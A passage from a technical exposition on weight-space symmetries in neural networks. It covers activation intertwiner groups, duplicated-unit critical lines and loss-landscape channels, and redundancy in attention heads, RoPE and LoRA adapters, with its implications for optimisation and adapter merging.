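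The Riccati equation needs only whitened inputs and an imbalance of the form D = δI. Dominé and colleagues' explicit solution also assumes that the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the narrower of the input and the output. This form of imbalance limits the width whenever δ is nonzero. If δ is positive, W1 W1^T has to be invertible, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs. By the same argument applied to W2, it can't have more hidden units than outputs if δ is negative. A width-3 version of the running example can therefore satisfy D = δI only for δ = 0. Dominé and colleagues show that LeCun initialisation, a standard scheme that scales each layer's random weights by its number of inputs, approaches D = δI as the layers become very wide.

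For any other imbalance, the three equations for the blocks of QQ^T are still closed, and one can integrate them numerically without knowing the individual units. The singular values of M show how much of the task the network has learned, and W1^T W1 shows whether the hidden layer has changed.

Nobody has yet reduced the second of these to a simple property of the initial weights. Dominé and colleagues point to the relative scale of the layers, while other researchers point to the rank of the initial weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham conjecture that what matters is the distance from the initial weights to the nearest set of low effective width, which would cover both small weights and large weights of low rank. But the large balanced start in the example (twice the identity in both layers) is far from every set of rank one and still ends with W1^T W1 = diag(3, 1). The conjecture would therefore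 have to include distance to the sets of rank two as well, and in a network of width 2 every start belongs to one of those.

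## How much of this survives when the hidden units are nonlinear?

Suppose the hidden layer applies a function σ, so that the network returns W2 σ(W1 x). Multiplying W1 by G changes the hidden vector from σ(z) to σ(G z), where z = W1 x. The second layer can undo this, whatever its weights, only if some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(G z) = B σ(z) for every z

since replacing W2 with W2 B^-1 then restores the old output. In other words, G has to pass through the activation, though it may come out as a different matrix. In a linear layer every G passes, and B = G. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the matrices that pass the intertwiner group of σ.

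Most activations act on each coordinate separately, so there is only one candidate for B. Setting z to each standard basis vector gives σ(G) = B σ(I), where σ acts on every entry. For the ReLU, σ(I) = I, so B is G with its negative entries set to zero.

Two more choices of z determine which G work for the ReLU. If z is minus the unit vector along axis j, then σ(z) is zero, so σ(G z) must be too, and column j of G has no negative entries. Now let z have the entry 1 in position j and −t in position k, with t positive and all other entries zero. Entry i of the right-hand side is Gij, and entry i of the left-hand side is max(0, Gij − t Gik). These agree for every t only if Gij or Gik is zero. Each row of G therefore has a single nonzero entry, so G can only reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers.

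The same kind of argument gives the groups for other activations. Godfrey and colleagues computed most of the groups below, and Zhao and colleagues list the ones for tanh and radial layers.

| Hidden layer | Matrices G that pass | Dimension at width h |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | All invertible matrices | h² |
| Radial | Rotations and reflections | h(h − 1)/2 |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings | h |
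| Powers z², z³ and so on | Permutations and nonzero rescalings | h |
| tanh | Permutations and sign flips | 0 |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Permutations | 0 |

Permutations of the hidden units commute with any function that treats all coordinates alike. Sign flips commute with tanh because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With the power z^d, multiplying a unit's input weights by c multiplies its value by c^d, so dividing its output weights by c^d leaves the network's output unchanged. A radial layer multiplies the whole hidden vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length. Rotations and reflections preserve that length, so the O(h) symmetry survives.

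Shears preserve the network's function only when the hidden units are linear. With ReLUs, the running example's reference solution, W1 = W2 = diag(√3, 1), and its version after the shear G = [1 1; 0 1] both return (3, 1) for the input (1, 1). For (1, −1), the reference network returns (3, 0) and the sheared network returns about (1.27, 0), because the sheared network's second hidden unit is off and can't cancel the second input's contribution to the first hidden unit.

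The rule requires a B that works with every second layer, but a particular second layer may allow more symmetries. Suppose the hidden units square their inputs and the only output is the sum of the squares. The network then computes ‖W1 x‖², which every rotation of the hidden layer preserves. For example, W1 = diag(√3, 1) and all its rotated versions compute 3x1² + x2². At width 2, only quarter and half turns before squaring are equivalent to a linear map after squaring. Other rotations introduce cross terms, but these cancel in the sum because the output weights are equal.

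### Does the function determine its units?

The table lists changes that always preserve the function. Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for one hidden layer of tanh units, there are no others if the network has no redundant units. A network has no redundant units if every unit has nonzero input and output weights and no two units have the same input weights and bias, up to an overall sign. Two such networks that compute the same function differ only in the order and signs of their units.

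With a single input, one can see why. For complex x, the term a tanh(wx + b) becomes infinite at a column of points with real part −b/w and spacing π/|w|. Its residue at each point is a/w. The column therefore determines a, w and b up to a common sign. Two units may share some of these points, but in any column the point closest to the real axis belongs to the unit with the largest |w|, so one can identify that unit, subtract it and repeat. Fefferman used complex singularities in 1994 to recover deep tanh networks under generic conditions.

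A ReLU unit a ReLU(w·x + b) puts a kink in the function along the hyperplane where w·x + b = 0. The position of the kink and the change of slope across it determine the unit up to positive rescaling, except for the side on which it is active. Changing the active side adds a linear function, because ReLU(t) = ReLU(−t) + t. Several units can therefore change sides together without changing the network's function if these linear functions cancel. For example, three input weight vectors of equal length at 120 degrees to each other sum to zero. If the three units have output weight 1 and zero bias, reversing all their input weights leaves the function unchanged, although no combination of permutation and positive rescaling turns the original weights into the reversed ones.

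Randomly chosen weights satisfy such a condition with probability zero. Other exceptions are units whose kinks coincide and units with no kink in the region where one observes the function. Deeper ReLU networks have more exceptions, because a later unit that is off can hide what an earlier unit does. Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that, when the layers don't get wider from input to output, there are networks with no symmetries beyond permutations and rescalings. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick extended this result in 2023 to architectures with no layer narrower than the input. Their experiments with random weights suggest that extra symmetries become more common with depth and rarer with width.

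It therefore makes much more sense to study individual hidden units here than in a linear network. If a two-layer tanh or ReLU network has no redundant units and avoids these coincidences, its function determines the input direction of every unit. A unit's deletion loss is also the same for all equivalent weight settings, because deletion removes the same term from the function whatever the unit's position or scale.

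Redundant units weaken the claim less than one might expect. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) consider smooth activations with no rescaling symmetry and assume that the smallest network that fits the target perfectly is unique up to permutation. For certain activations and data that cover the whole input space, they prove that every wider network that fits the target perfectly contains the same units. Some of these units may appear as several copies that divide the original output weight among them, and any remaining units form groups whose contributions to the output cancel.

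In a test of this, 50 student networks with ten hidden units each learned to imitate a teacher with four. All 50 reached a loss below 10^−16, and each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group that together contributed nothing to the output. The result doesn't cover the standard sigmoid or softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU). Both allow further changes of the kind described above, because sigmoid(−t) = 1 − sigmoid(t) and softplus(−t) = softplus(t) − t, and the constant or linear parts of several units can cancel.

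### The case for ReLU units

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the ReLU's symmetry group may justify the common practice of interpreting a network one unit at a time. The group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that permute the positive half-axes of the hidden layer. Any finite set of rays that the group maps to itself must lie along the axes. One can therefore recover the axes from the group alone, which is impossible for GL(h) or O(h).

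They checked the rule on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one layer, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation, as expected if later layers can undo a permutation and rescaling but not a rotation.

A second experiment used network dissection, which counts the units whose activity matches one of a fixed list of visual concepts. Rotating the hidden layer away from its axes reduced the count in a standard ResNet-50 image classifier. The count didn't fall in a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation there.

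This fits the idea that the ReLU makes its axes special, but the networks without it had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so a change of basis could remove fewer of them. The theorem also identifies the axes without implying that anything meaningful lies along them. A layer without an activation can have special axes too, since an optimiser such as Adam can create them.

Two networks can also learn the same task without computing the same function. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, using a connecting layer that could only permute and rescale channels. At all but one of the positions where they joined the networks, the combined network came within ten percentage points of the originals' accuracy. With a connecting layer that could also mix channels, it nearly matched the originals' accuracy. Permutations and rescalings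 therefore account for much of the difference between separately trained networks, but the networks' units do not match one to one.

### Lines of critical points from copied units

Surfaces of critical points remain even without the continuous symmetry, because a network can have more hidden units than it needs. Two units with the same incoming weights can then replace one, splitting its outgoing weight between them in any proportion. Permutations and sign flips don't create these surfaces, since they only map a critical point to separate copies of itself.

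Fukumizu and Amari described the construction in 2000. It starts from a critical point of a network with one output, where one hidden unit has input weights w and a nonzero output weight a. It adds a second unit with the same input weights and gives the two copies the output weights (1 − g)a and ga. The network computes the same function for every number g.

All gradients also remain zero. Let ℓ' be the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the output. The gradient for either copy's output weight is the average of ℓ' σ(w·x), which was already zero in the smaller network. The gradient for its input weights is the copy's output weight times the average of ℓ' σ'(w·x) x. This average is also zero, because a times it was zero in the smaller network and a is nonzero. So every g gives a critical point, and these points form a straight line.

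Whether the line contains minima depends on what happens when the copies separate. Suppose the smaller network is at a strict local minimum. Move the first copy's input weights by gu and the second's by −(1 − g)u. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the loss changes by

½ g(1 − g) u^T B u, where B is the average of a ℓ' σ''(w·x) x x^T

The factor g(1 − g) is positive when g is between 0 and 1 and negative outside that interval. If all eigenvalues of B are positive, the points between 0 and 1 are local minima and those outside are saddles. If all are negative, the points outside are local minima and those between are saddles. If B has eigenvalues of both signs, the points are saddles both between 0 and 1 and outside.

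Two squaring units make this concrete. Let them compute a1(w1·x)² + a2(w2·x)² plus a constant, and let the target be 3x1² + x2². With standard Gaussian inputs and the best constant, half the average squared error is ‖T − S‖², where T = diag(3, 1) and S = a1 w1 w1^T + a2 w2 w2^T. A single unit does best with a = 3 and w = (1, 0), which gives S = diag(3, 0) and a loss of 1. Now copy it:

- At g = ½, both copies have output weight 1.5. If their input weights spread to (1, t) and (1, −t), S becomes diag(3, 3t²), and the loss falls from 1 to zero at t = 0.58.
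- At g = 2, the output weights are −3 and 6. As long as their signs differ, S has at most one positive eigenvalue, whereas T has two. No such S gives a loss below 1, so this is a local minimum, even though two units are enough for a perfect fit.

Additional outputs usually remove these traps, because separating the copies' output weights as well as their input weights can then lower the loss. If we add a vector e to the first copy's output weights and subtract it from the second's, while u separates their input weights, the loss gains the term e^T C u. Here C is the average of ℓ' σ'(w·x) x^T, and ℓ' is now a vector. At a critical point a^T C has to be zero, so C is zero with one output but can be nonzero with several. If C isn't zero, choosing e large relative to u, with the right sign, lowers the loss for every g. In a linear network σ'' is zero, so the decrease comes entirely from this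 term, including at the second plateau of the running example.

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often training ends on such a stretch of minima. They trained networks of one to five hidden units, without biases, on a function of two inputs with one output. Depending on width, 10% to 30% of runs ended with duplicate units. Adding biases removed nearly all of these minima. They also cite theoretical work that predicts the same for networks with several outputs or more layers.

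### Four ways to embed a smaller network

Copying a unit works for any activation, and certain activations allow other constructions too. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* collects four ways to turn a critical point of a network with r units into critical points of one with r + 1 units. A unit here can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

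| Property of the activation | Weights of the new unit | Dimensions added |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | A copy of one unit's input weights and a share of its output weights | 1 |
| Some input weights always give zero | Those input weights, with zero output weights | 0 |
| Scales with the input weights, like the ReLU | A rescaled copy of one unit's input weights and a share of its output weights | 2 |
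| Linear in the input weights | Any combination of all units' input weights, and any combination of their output weights | 2r |

In the first, third and fourth rows, the old units' output weights change to compensate. The linear case gives by far the largest set, because the new unit can combine all the old units. The count of 2r assumes that the old units are linearly independent. It matches the earlier formula for critical orbits, 2hr − r², which grows by 2r with each added hidden unit.

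Each construction has a matching restriction on the weights that gradient flow preserves. Two identical units receive identical gradients and stay identical. A unit that is switched off, with zero output weights, stays off. Proportional ReLU units stay proportional, and in a linear layer every linear relation persists. Weights that satisfy such a restriction behave like those of a narrower network for the rest of training. Zhang, Saxe and Latham note that the saddles visited during training in their examples come from the last three rows. In those networks, units that start from random weights may become proportional or stay near zero, but nothing in training pushes them to become exact copies.

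Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) address whether this list is complete in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*. They study surfaces that gradient flow never leaves, whatever the data and the loss. For generic two-layer networks with one output and an analytic, non-polynomial activation, which excludes the ReLU, they prove that all such surfaces come from symmetries. For two exponential units with a single input, a1 e^(w1 x) + a2 e^(w2 x), the only nontrivial surface of this kind is the one where the two units are equal. Such a network can't have a conserved quantity like the imbalance D, because every level set of that quantity would be another such surface. Other surfaces may exist for particular datasets.

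### How many solutions, and how many saddles?

Copying also connects solutions that would otherwise be separate. If r units are just enough to fit the target and the solution is unique up to permutation, the perfect networks of width r are r! isolated points. Şimşek and colleagues prove that one more unit joins them into a single connected set. With a spare unit, one can exchange units 1 and 2 without changing the function:

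1. Move the spare unit's input weights to those of unit 1 while its output weight is zero.
2. Shift the output weight from unit 1 to the spare unit.
3. Unit 1 is now free, so turn it into a copy of unit 2 in the same way.
4. Unit 2 is then free to take over from the spare unit.

At width 3, the linear network could make the same exchange by a smooth rotation. In the nonlinear network, the path is made of straight pieces, and the set of solutions is made of flat pieces that meet. For r = 2 and width 3, there are 12 flat pieces. In six of them, one unit has zero output weight, and in the other six, two units have the same input weights.

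Şimşek and colleagues compare the number of solution pieces with the number of flat pieces made of critical points copied from narrower networks. A critical point with r distinct units gives one piece for every way of assigning the wider network's m units to those r so that each of the r is used at least once. Suppose a solution needs at least 30 units and the network has 31. Each critical point of a 29-unit network then produces about 6.6 times as many critical pieces as there are solution pieces. If the network has 300 units instead, their upper bound on the ratio for all narrower critical points together is below 0.0001, provided that the narrower networks don't have too many critical points.

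In their experiments, five-unit students of a four-unit teacher reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starts, while 45-unit students always did. This agrees with the count, but the count isn't a probability, because it doesn't measure how large a region of starting weights leads towards each piece. The copied critical points also aren't all equally dangerous. If the narrower network was at a strict saddle, every copy is a strict saddle too, whereas copies of a local minimum can be saddles or minima. Şimşek and colleagues also leave open whether there are other kinds of critical points.

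### Channels that run to infinity

Martinelli and colleagues found long channels beside these lines of copied units. Along each channel, the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly, as two units' input weights approach each other and their output weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative.

Write the two input vectors as w + εd and w − εd, where d has length one, and the output weights as c/2 + k/(2ε) and c/2 − k/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the large parts form a difference quotient, and the pair's contribution approaches

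c σ(w·x) + k (d·x) σ'(w·x)

The second term multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate, σ'(w·x). For softplus units, the gate is the sigmoid, and the term is a gated linear unit, which some larger networks include by design. Two ordinary units can therefore approximate a function that they can't compute exactly with finite weights.

In a linear network, σ' is 1, so the same construction has a linear function of x as its limit, which finite weights can already produce. Martinelli and colleagues cite a proof that linear networks have no local minima at infinity.

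In a channel, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as ε² and the slope along the channel shrinks as ε³, while the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows as 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η can follow the channel only until this eigenvalue reaches about 2/η, so it stops at an ε of order √η. The stopping point looks like an ordinary flat minimum with finite weights. Even with more accurate solvers, 1/ε never exceeded a few hundred.

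Martinelli and colleagues found that training from standard random weights had a substantial probability of ending in a channel on every dataset they tried, and a higher one when the target was rough. Losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. In one small example, where two units without biases fit a curve with a wiggle in the middle, the best solution lies at the end of a channel. The experiments used small, fully connected networks, and nobody has yet measured how common channels are in large models.

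A channel also limits the case for treating single units as meaningful on their own, because there the meaningful object is the pair. With k = 1 and ε = 0.01, the output weights are about 50 and −50. The function may determine both units exactly, up to order and sign, but deleting either one leaves nothing to cancel the other's large contribution.

### Units that take turns

A linear network that starts from small random weights learns its modes one at a time, while its hidden units develop together. When each unit's value is quadratic in its input weights, the units can instead develop one at a time while the modes are learned together.

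Near zero, the rate of change of such a unit's weights is quadratic in those weights. The simplest equation of this type is dv/dt = v², with the solution

v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1, at time 999. Under the linear equation dv/dt = v, the second would be at 0.9, because exponential growth preserves ratios. Quadratic growth turns a 10% lead into a ratio of more than 100, and this ratio increases as the starting weights shrink.

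Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove a version for units with vector weights and one output. If the matrix that relates the data to the output has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and the weights start at a small random size ε, almost surely one unit reaches order 1 while the others are still of order ε. The network is then close to one with a single active unit. By a heuristic argument, it approaches a saddle, where another unit outgrows the rest, and the process repeats. Each drop in the loss corresponds to a particular unit, so plotting the units shows what the network is learning.

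Linear self-attention belongs to this class. An attention head uses the product of its key and query weight matrices to compute how strongly each position in a sequence should draw on the others. Without the usual softmax, these strengths are quadratic in the weights. The unit that grows in this case is the attention head.

Because of this difference, adding hidden units should shorten both the first plateau and the next one in the quadratic case, but not in a linear network. In a linear network, the strengths of the target determine when each mode appears, and extra units don't change them. In the quadratic case, the timing depends on the gaps between the units' random starting weights, which shrink as the number of units grows. The equation dv/dt = v² illustrates this, although it leaves out the effect of the first unit on the second. With ten Gaussian starting values of standard deviation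 0.001, the two largest are typically 0.0015 and 0.0010, and they take off at times of about 650 and 1,000. With a hundred, the two largest are typically 0.0025 and 0.0021, and they take off at about 400 and 470.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested the prediction on targets with three modes, with strengths in the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus, while widening a linear network hardly affected its loss curve. Making the three strengths equal removes the intermediate plateaus in a linear network, but it only shortened them in linear self-attention, because the random differences between heads remained.

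With squaring units, the learning dynamics depend on whether the output weights are trained, not only on the activation. If all output weights are fixed at 1, the network computes ‖W1 x‖², and with the Gaussian data above, gradient flow gives dW1/dt = 4 W1 (T − W1^T W1). Apart from the factor 4, this is the equation for the balanced linear network with W2 = W1^T. The network learns the modes one after another, and every unit contributes to each mode, as expected from the O(h) symmetry. The growth near zero becomes quadratic only when the output weights are trained as well, which allows one unit to outgrow the others.

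ReLU units fall between these cases because their values scale with the input weights but are not linear in them. In Zhang, Saxe and Latham's small example, the input weights of all active units lie along one ray during the intermediate plateau and along two rays at the end. The network adds a new direction at each step, and several units can share a direction, each with its own scale.

### Nearly linear and partly linear layers

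An exact symmetry group can shrink abruptly when the network barely changes. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a fixed slope α instead of setting them to zero. At α = 1 it is linear and the symmetry group is the full GL(h), but for every other positive α only permutations and positive rescalings remain. The leaky ReLU's output is αz + (1 − α) ReLU(z), so at α = 0.99 the sheared network from the start of this section differs from the reference by only 1% as much as it did with ReLU. For the input (1, −1), the first outputs differ by 0.017 instead of 1.73. You can therefore still infer very little from the function about which units produced it, even though the exact symmetry group is small.

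For hidden values up to 0.1, tanh(z) differs from z by at most about 0.3%, so a tanh network with small starting weights begins like a linear one, and its weights approach rank one. Its later training may differ because tanh(2z) isn't a multiple of tanh(z), so two tanh units with proportional weights generally can't be merged into one. As the weights grow, nothing keeps them at rank one or moves them toward the saddle of a one-unit network. Zhang, Saxe and Latham conclude that tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general.

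For other smooth activations, they argue that the lowest power of the weights that appears near zero determines the early behaviour. The activation z tanh(z) is close to z² for small z, and in their simulation a network with this activation learned one unit at a time.

A ReLU network can also be exactly linear on its training data. This happens, for example, if we give each hidden unit in the reference solution a bias of 2, cancel its effect with output biases, and keep all training inputs between −1 and 1. Both hidden values are then positive on all the data, so the ReLUs don't change them. Any G that keeps the hidden values positive, including the shear, leaves the training loss unchanged. The original and sheared networks agree on the whole square that contains the data, but for the input (−2, 0) the first output is about −3.5 in the original network and −6 in the sheared one.

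Zhao and colleagues distinguish such changes, which preserve the function on some of the data, from those that preserve it everywhere. Braun and colleagues made changes of the first kind to unused input directions in their MNIST networks. A unit that is off for every training example gives even more freedom, since its output weights can take any value without affecting the training loss. So in a ReLU network, the number of directions in which one can mix units without affecting the loss depends on the data as well as the architecture, and can change during training as units switch on or off.

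## Where does the full symmetry occur inside larger models?

The proof that G and its inverse cancel needs only two weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. The rest of the model can be nonlinear, provided that it depends on these two matrices only through their product. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this condition for extending a symmetry from part of a network to the whole in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have two such products in every attention head, and a popular fine-tuning method adds more of these products.

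### Two products in every attention head

A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a vector of n numbers. Attention heads move information between the positions in a text. For the vector x at one position, a head computes a query W_Q x, and for the vector y at every position it computes a key W_K y and a value W_V y. Each of these has d numbers, where d is usually much smaller than n. The dot product of a query and a key is a score. The softmax function turns the scores for one query into positive weights a1, a2, … that sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix W_O turns the result back into n numbers:

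score = (W_Q x)^T (W_K y) = x^T (W_Q^T W_K) y
output = W_O (a1 W_V y1 + a2 W_V y2 + …) = (W_O W_V)(a1 y1 + a2 y2 + …)

Queries and keys therefore matter only through the product W_Q^T W_K, and values and outputs only through W_O W_V. For any invertible d by d matrices G and G', the changes

W_K → G W_K,  W_Q → G^-T W_Q
W_V → G' W_V,  W_O → W_O G'^-1

leave both products alone. Each product is a two-layer linear network with d hidden units.

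The running example fits into a head with n = d = 2. Let W_Q = W_K = diag(√3, 1), so that the product is diag(3, 1). The shear G = [1 1; 0 1] gives

W_K = [√3 1; 0 1],  W_Q = [√3 0; −√3 1]

and the product is still diag(3, 1). The first coordinate of the key now responds to both inputs, while every score stays the same.

A layer usually has several heads and adds up their outputs, so reordering the heads also leaves the result unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that these changes are the only ones that do so if all the matrices have rank d and no two heads share the same query-key product. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions.

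At such settings each product has an orbit of dimension d². Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, compares the total dimension of these orbits with the number of weights. If H heads divide the model's width n equally, so that d = n/H, the layer has 4n² weights and 2Hd² redundant dimensions. The redundant fraction is therefore 1/(2H), which is half with one head and about 6% with eight. Morrow suggests that this lower redundancy may explain part of the advantage of using several heads. But no experiment in the paper separates its effect from other differences between one head and many, such as the ability to attend to several positions in different ways.

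In whole models the fraction of redundant dimensions is smaller still. Twelve layers of twelve heads with d = 64 have 1,179,648 redundant dimensions. This agrees with *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, which reports over 1.1 million in a model with 110 million weights, or about 1%.

Biases add a little more redundancy. A bias on the keys adds the same number to all the scores for a given query, which doesn't change the softmax output. The attention weights sum to one, so averaging leaves a bias on the values unchanged, and it can be merged into the output bias.

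### How position encodings and normalisation shrink the first symmetry

Attention as described so far takes no account of word order. Many current models supply it through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which divides the d coordinates of queries and keys into d/2 planes and rotates each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane turns at its own speed. The score then depends on the distance τ between the two positions:

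score = x^T W_Q^T R(τ) W_K y

where R(τ) contains the rotations for all the planes. Now there is a matrix between the two factors. If we replace W_Q with A W_Q and W_K with B W_K, the scores stay the same for all inputs only if A^T R(τ) B = R(τ) at every distance. (This again assumes that the two matrices have rank d.) At τ = 0, R is the identity, so A^T must equal B^-1. The condition for the other distances becomes

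B^-1 R(τ) B = R(τ)

so B has to commute with all the rotations.

If the planes rotate at different speeds, B can't mix them. Within one plane, the matrices that commute with rotations are rotations combined with a rescaling, so B has two free numbers per plane and d in total. A head with d = 128 therefore has 128 redundant query-key dimensions instead of 16,384. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that planes with the same speed can mix. If m planes share a speed, they contribute 2m² dimensions instead of 2m.

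The shear in the example doesn't commute with rotations. When both tokens are (1, 0), the shear leaves the score at τ = 0 unchanged at 3. At a distance where R rotates the key a quarter turn anticlockwise, it changes the score from 0 to −3.

Tran and colleagues prove that no other query-key changes remain symmetries under RoPE, again for almost all weights. Values and outputs keep their full GL(d) symmetry, since RoPE rotates only queries and keys. Older sinusoidal encodings, which add a fixed vector to each token before the attention layer, preserve both symmetries.

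Tran and colleagues also argue that the smaller symmetry group lets RoPE attention represent more functions, and that this helps explain its popularity. But the gain is small. In a head with d = 64 and n = 768, which has 196,608 weights, RoPE increases the number of weight dimensions that affect the head's function by 4,032.

Normalisation also shrinks the symmetry. Some models divide each query and key by its length before taking the dot product, so the score depends only on the angle between them. Rotating or reflecting queries and keys together preserves this angle, as does multiplying either weight matrix by a positive number, but a shear can change it. The symmetry is then O(d) plus these two rescalings. Models often also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain. If the gains are all different, a rotation would mix coordinates with different gains, so only the rescalings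 and signed permutations remain, with the gains permuted along with the coordinates.

The same thing happens in the residual stream, the vector that all layers of a transformer share. *ARO* (2026) notes that RMSNorm without gains, a normalisation that divides a vector by its root mean square, commutes with rotations, so one can rotate the whole stream if every layer's matrices change to match. For RMSNorm with separate learned gains, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) uses signed permutations instead.

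In grouped-query attention, several heads use the same keys and values, so the same G must apply to every head in the group. Llama-2-70B, a language model, has 64 heads per layer in eight groups, with d = 128. Each layer therefore has 8 · 128 = 1,024 redundant dimensions for queries and keys and 8 · 128² = 131,072 for values and outputs. Over 80 layers, the total is about 10.6 million redundant dimensions, in a model with 70 billion weights.

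### Why interpretability researchers read the products

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) treats W_Q^T W_K, the QK circuit, and W_O W_V, the OV circuit, as the basic objects in a head. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what an attended token adds to the output. Both matrices are n × n, so one can interpret them in terms of the vectors that enter and leave the head. The d coordinates between the two factors have no such meaning, because G can replace them with any d independent linear combinations of them.

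RoPE complicates this a little, because it replaces the single QK matrix with one for every distance τ. When the planes rotate at different speeds, every remaining symmetry preserves each plane's contribution to the score. It is therefore meaningful to ask how much a particular plane contributes at a particular distance, but not what a single coordinate within the plane does.

The coordinates still matter for interventions that act on them directly, such as quantization, which rounds weights or activations to a few bits to save memory. The rounding errors depend on the axes. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the freedom to change basis to learn bases in which quantization degrades a language model less.

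### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It freezes a weight matrix W0 and trains only a correction to it:

W = W0 + B A

If W0 is m by n, then B is m by r and A is r by n, where r is small, such as 16. The loss depends on the two factors only through their product B A, so the adapter has a full GL(r) symmetry, A → G A and B → B G^-1, even though the model around it is nonlinear. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 weights, and the symmetry makes 256 dimensions of that weight space redundant.

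These few dimensions hardly matter for storage, but they can have a large effect on training, because two adapters that give the same model can give different models after one gradient step. For example, suppose r = m = n = 1, so that A and B are numbers a and b. Let their product be 1, and let the slope of the loss with respect to the product be g = 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes b by −0.1a and a by −0.1b. From (b, a) = (1, 1), both factors become 0.9 and the product becomes 0.81. From (2, 0.5), the factors become 1.95 and 0.3, and the product becomes 0.585.

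Adam without memory, which moves both factors by 0.1 here, has the same problem. One remedy is to divide b's gradient by a² and a's gradient by b². The new product is then

(b − ηg/a)(a − ηg/b) = ab − 2ηg + η²g²/(ab)

which depends on the factors only through ab. Here are the new products for three factorisations of 1:

| Factors (b, a) | Gradient step | Adam without memory | Rescaled gradient step |
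|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.585 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| (10, 0.1) | −8.99 | 0 | 0.81 |

For matrices, the rescaled step multiplies B's gradient by (A A^T)^-1 from the right and A's gradient by (B^T B)^-1 from the left. Zhang and Pilanci proposed this for adapters in *Riemannian Preconditioned LoRA* (2024). LoRA normally starts with B at zero, where B^T B has no inverse, so in practice one adds a small multiple of the identity before inverting. This makes the invariance only approximate while B is small.

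Adaptive optimisers with momentum are harder to repair, because their running averages come from earlier steps and also depend on the factorisation. *LoRA Done RITE* (Yen et al., 2025) introduces an optimiser for this case, called LoRA-RITE. Replacing Adam with LoRA-RITE to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small language model, raised accuracy by 4.6% on the Super-Natural Instructions benchmark and by 3.5% across four others. These gains don't isolate the effect of invariance, because LoRA-RITE also changes how large a step the adapter takes in each direction. A different rule for step sizes could help even if it depended on the factorisation.

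### Averaging the factors is not averaging the adapters

People often want to combine adapters. They may have trained one for each of several tasks, or be using federated learning, in which several parties train on private data and a server regularly merges the results. The simplest method is to average the B's and the A's separately, but this can fail completely.

Take two scalar adapters with factors (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both products are 1, so the adapters are identical as far as the model is concerned, and any sensible average should also be 1. But the mean of the B's is 0 and so is the mean of the A's, so the merged adapter does nothing. For any two adapters,

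mean of the products − product of the means = ¼ (B1 − B2)(A1 − A2)

In the scalar case this is ¼ · 2 · 2 = 1, the whole adapter. Balanced training doesn't prevent the error, because both adapters in the example are already balanced.

By the formula, the error vanishes if the adapters share a factor. Sun and colleagues (2024) use this in a federated method called FFA-LoRA, which freezes A at its random starting value and trains only B. But each adapter can then respond only to the r input directions set by that starting value.

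A server can also average the products, but the mean of two products of rank r can have rank 2r, so it may not fit into an adapter of the original size. FLoRA (Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger adapter and stacks the factors. Placing B1 and B2 side by side and A1 on top of A2 gives exactly B1 A1 + B2 A2. FedEx-LoRA (Singhal and colleagues, 2025) averages the factors as usual, then adds the difference between the mean of the products and the product of the averaged factors to the frozen matrix W0.

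KnOTS (Stoica and colleagues, 2025) merges adapters trained on different tasks after a joint singular value decomposition of all the products expresses them in shared coordinates. It improved on existing merging methods by up to 4.3% on vision and language benchmarks. Because KnOTS starts from the products, its result doesn't depend on how each adapter was factorised.

Another option is to align the adapters' factors with a suitable G before averaging them. In the scalar example, G = −1 turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which removes the error. If the adapters have different products, alignment can reduce the error but not remove it.

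Tran and colleagues tested this kind of alignment on attention heads. They took small image and text transformers with six layers and four heads per layer, and retrained the first attention layer several times from different starting weights with the rest of the model frozen. They moved the weights along a straight line from one retrained version to another and measured how far the loss rose above a linear interpolation of the two endpoint losses. Matching the heads first left 62% to 91% of the original rise, depending on the dataset and the position encoding. Also rotating the coordinates inside each head left 10% to 16%, and optimising over the whole symmetry group left 7% to 12%.

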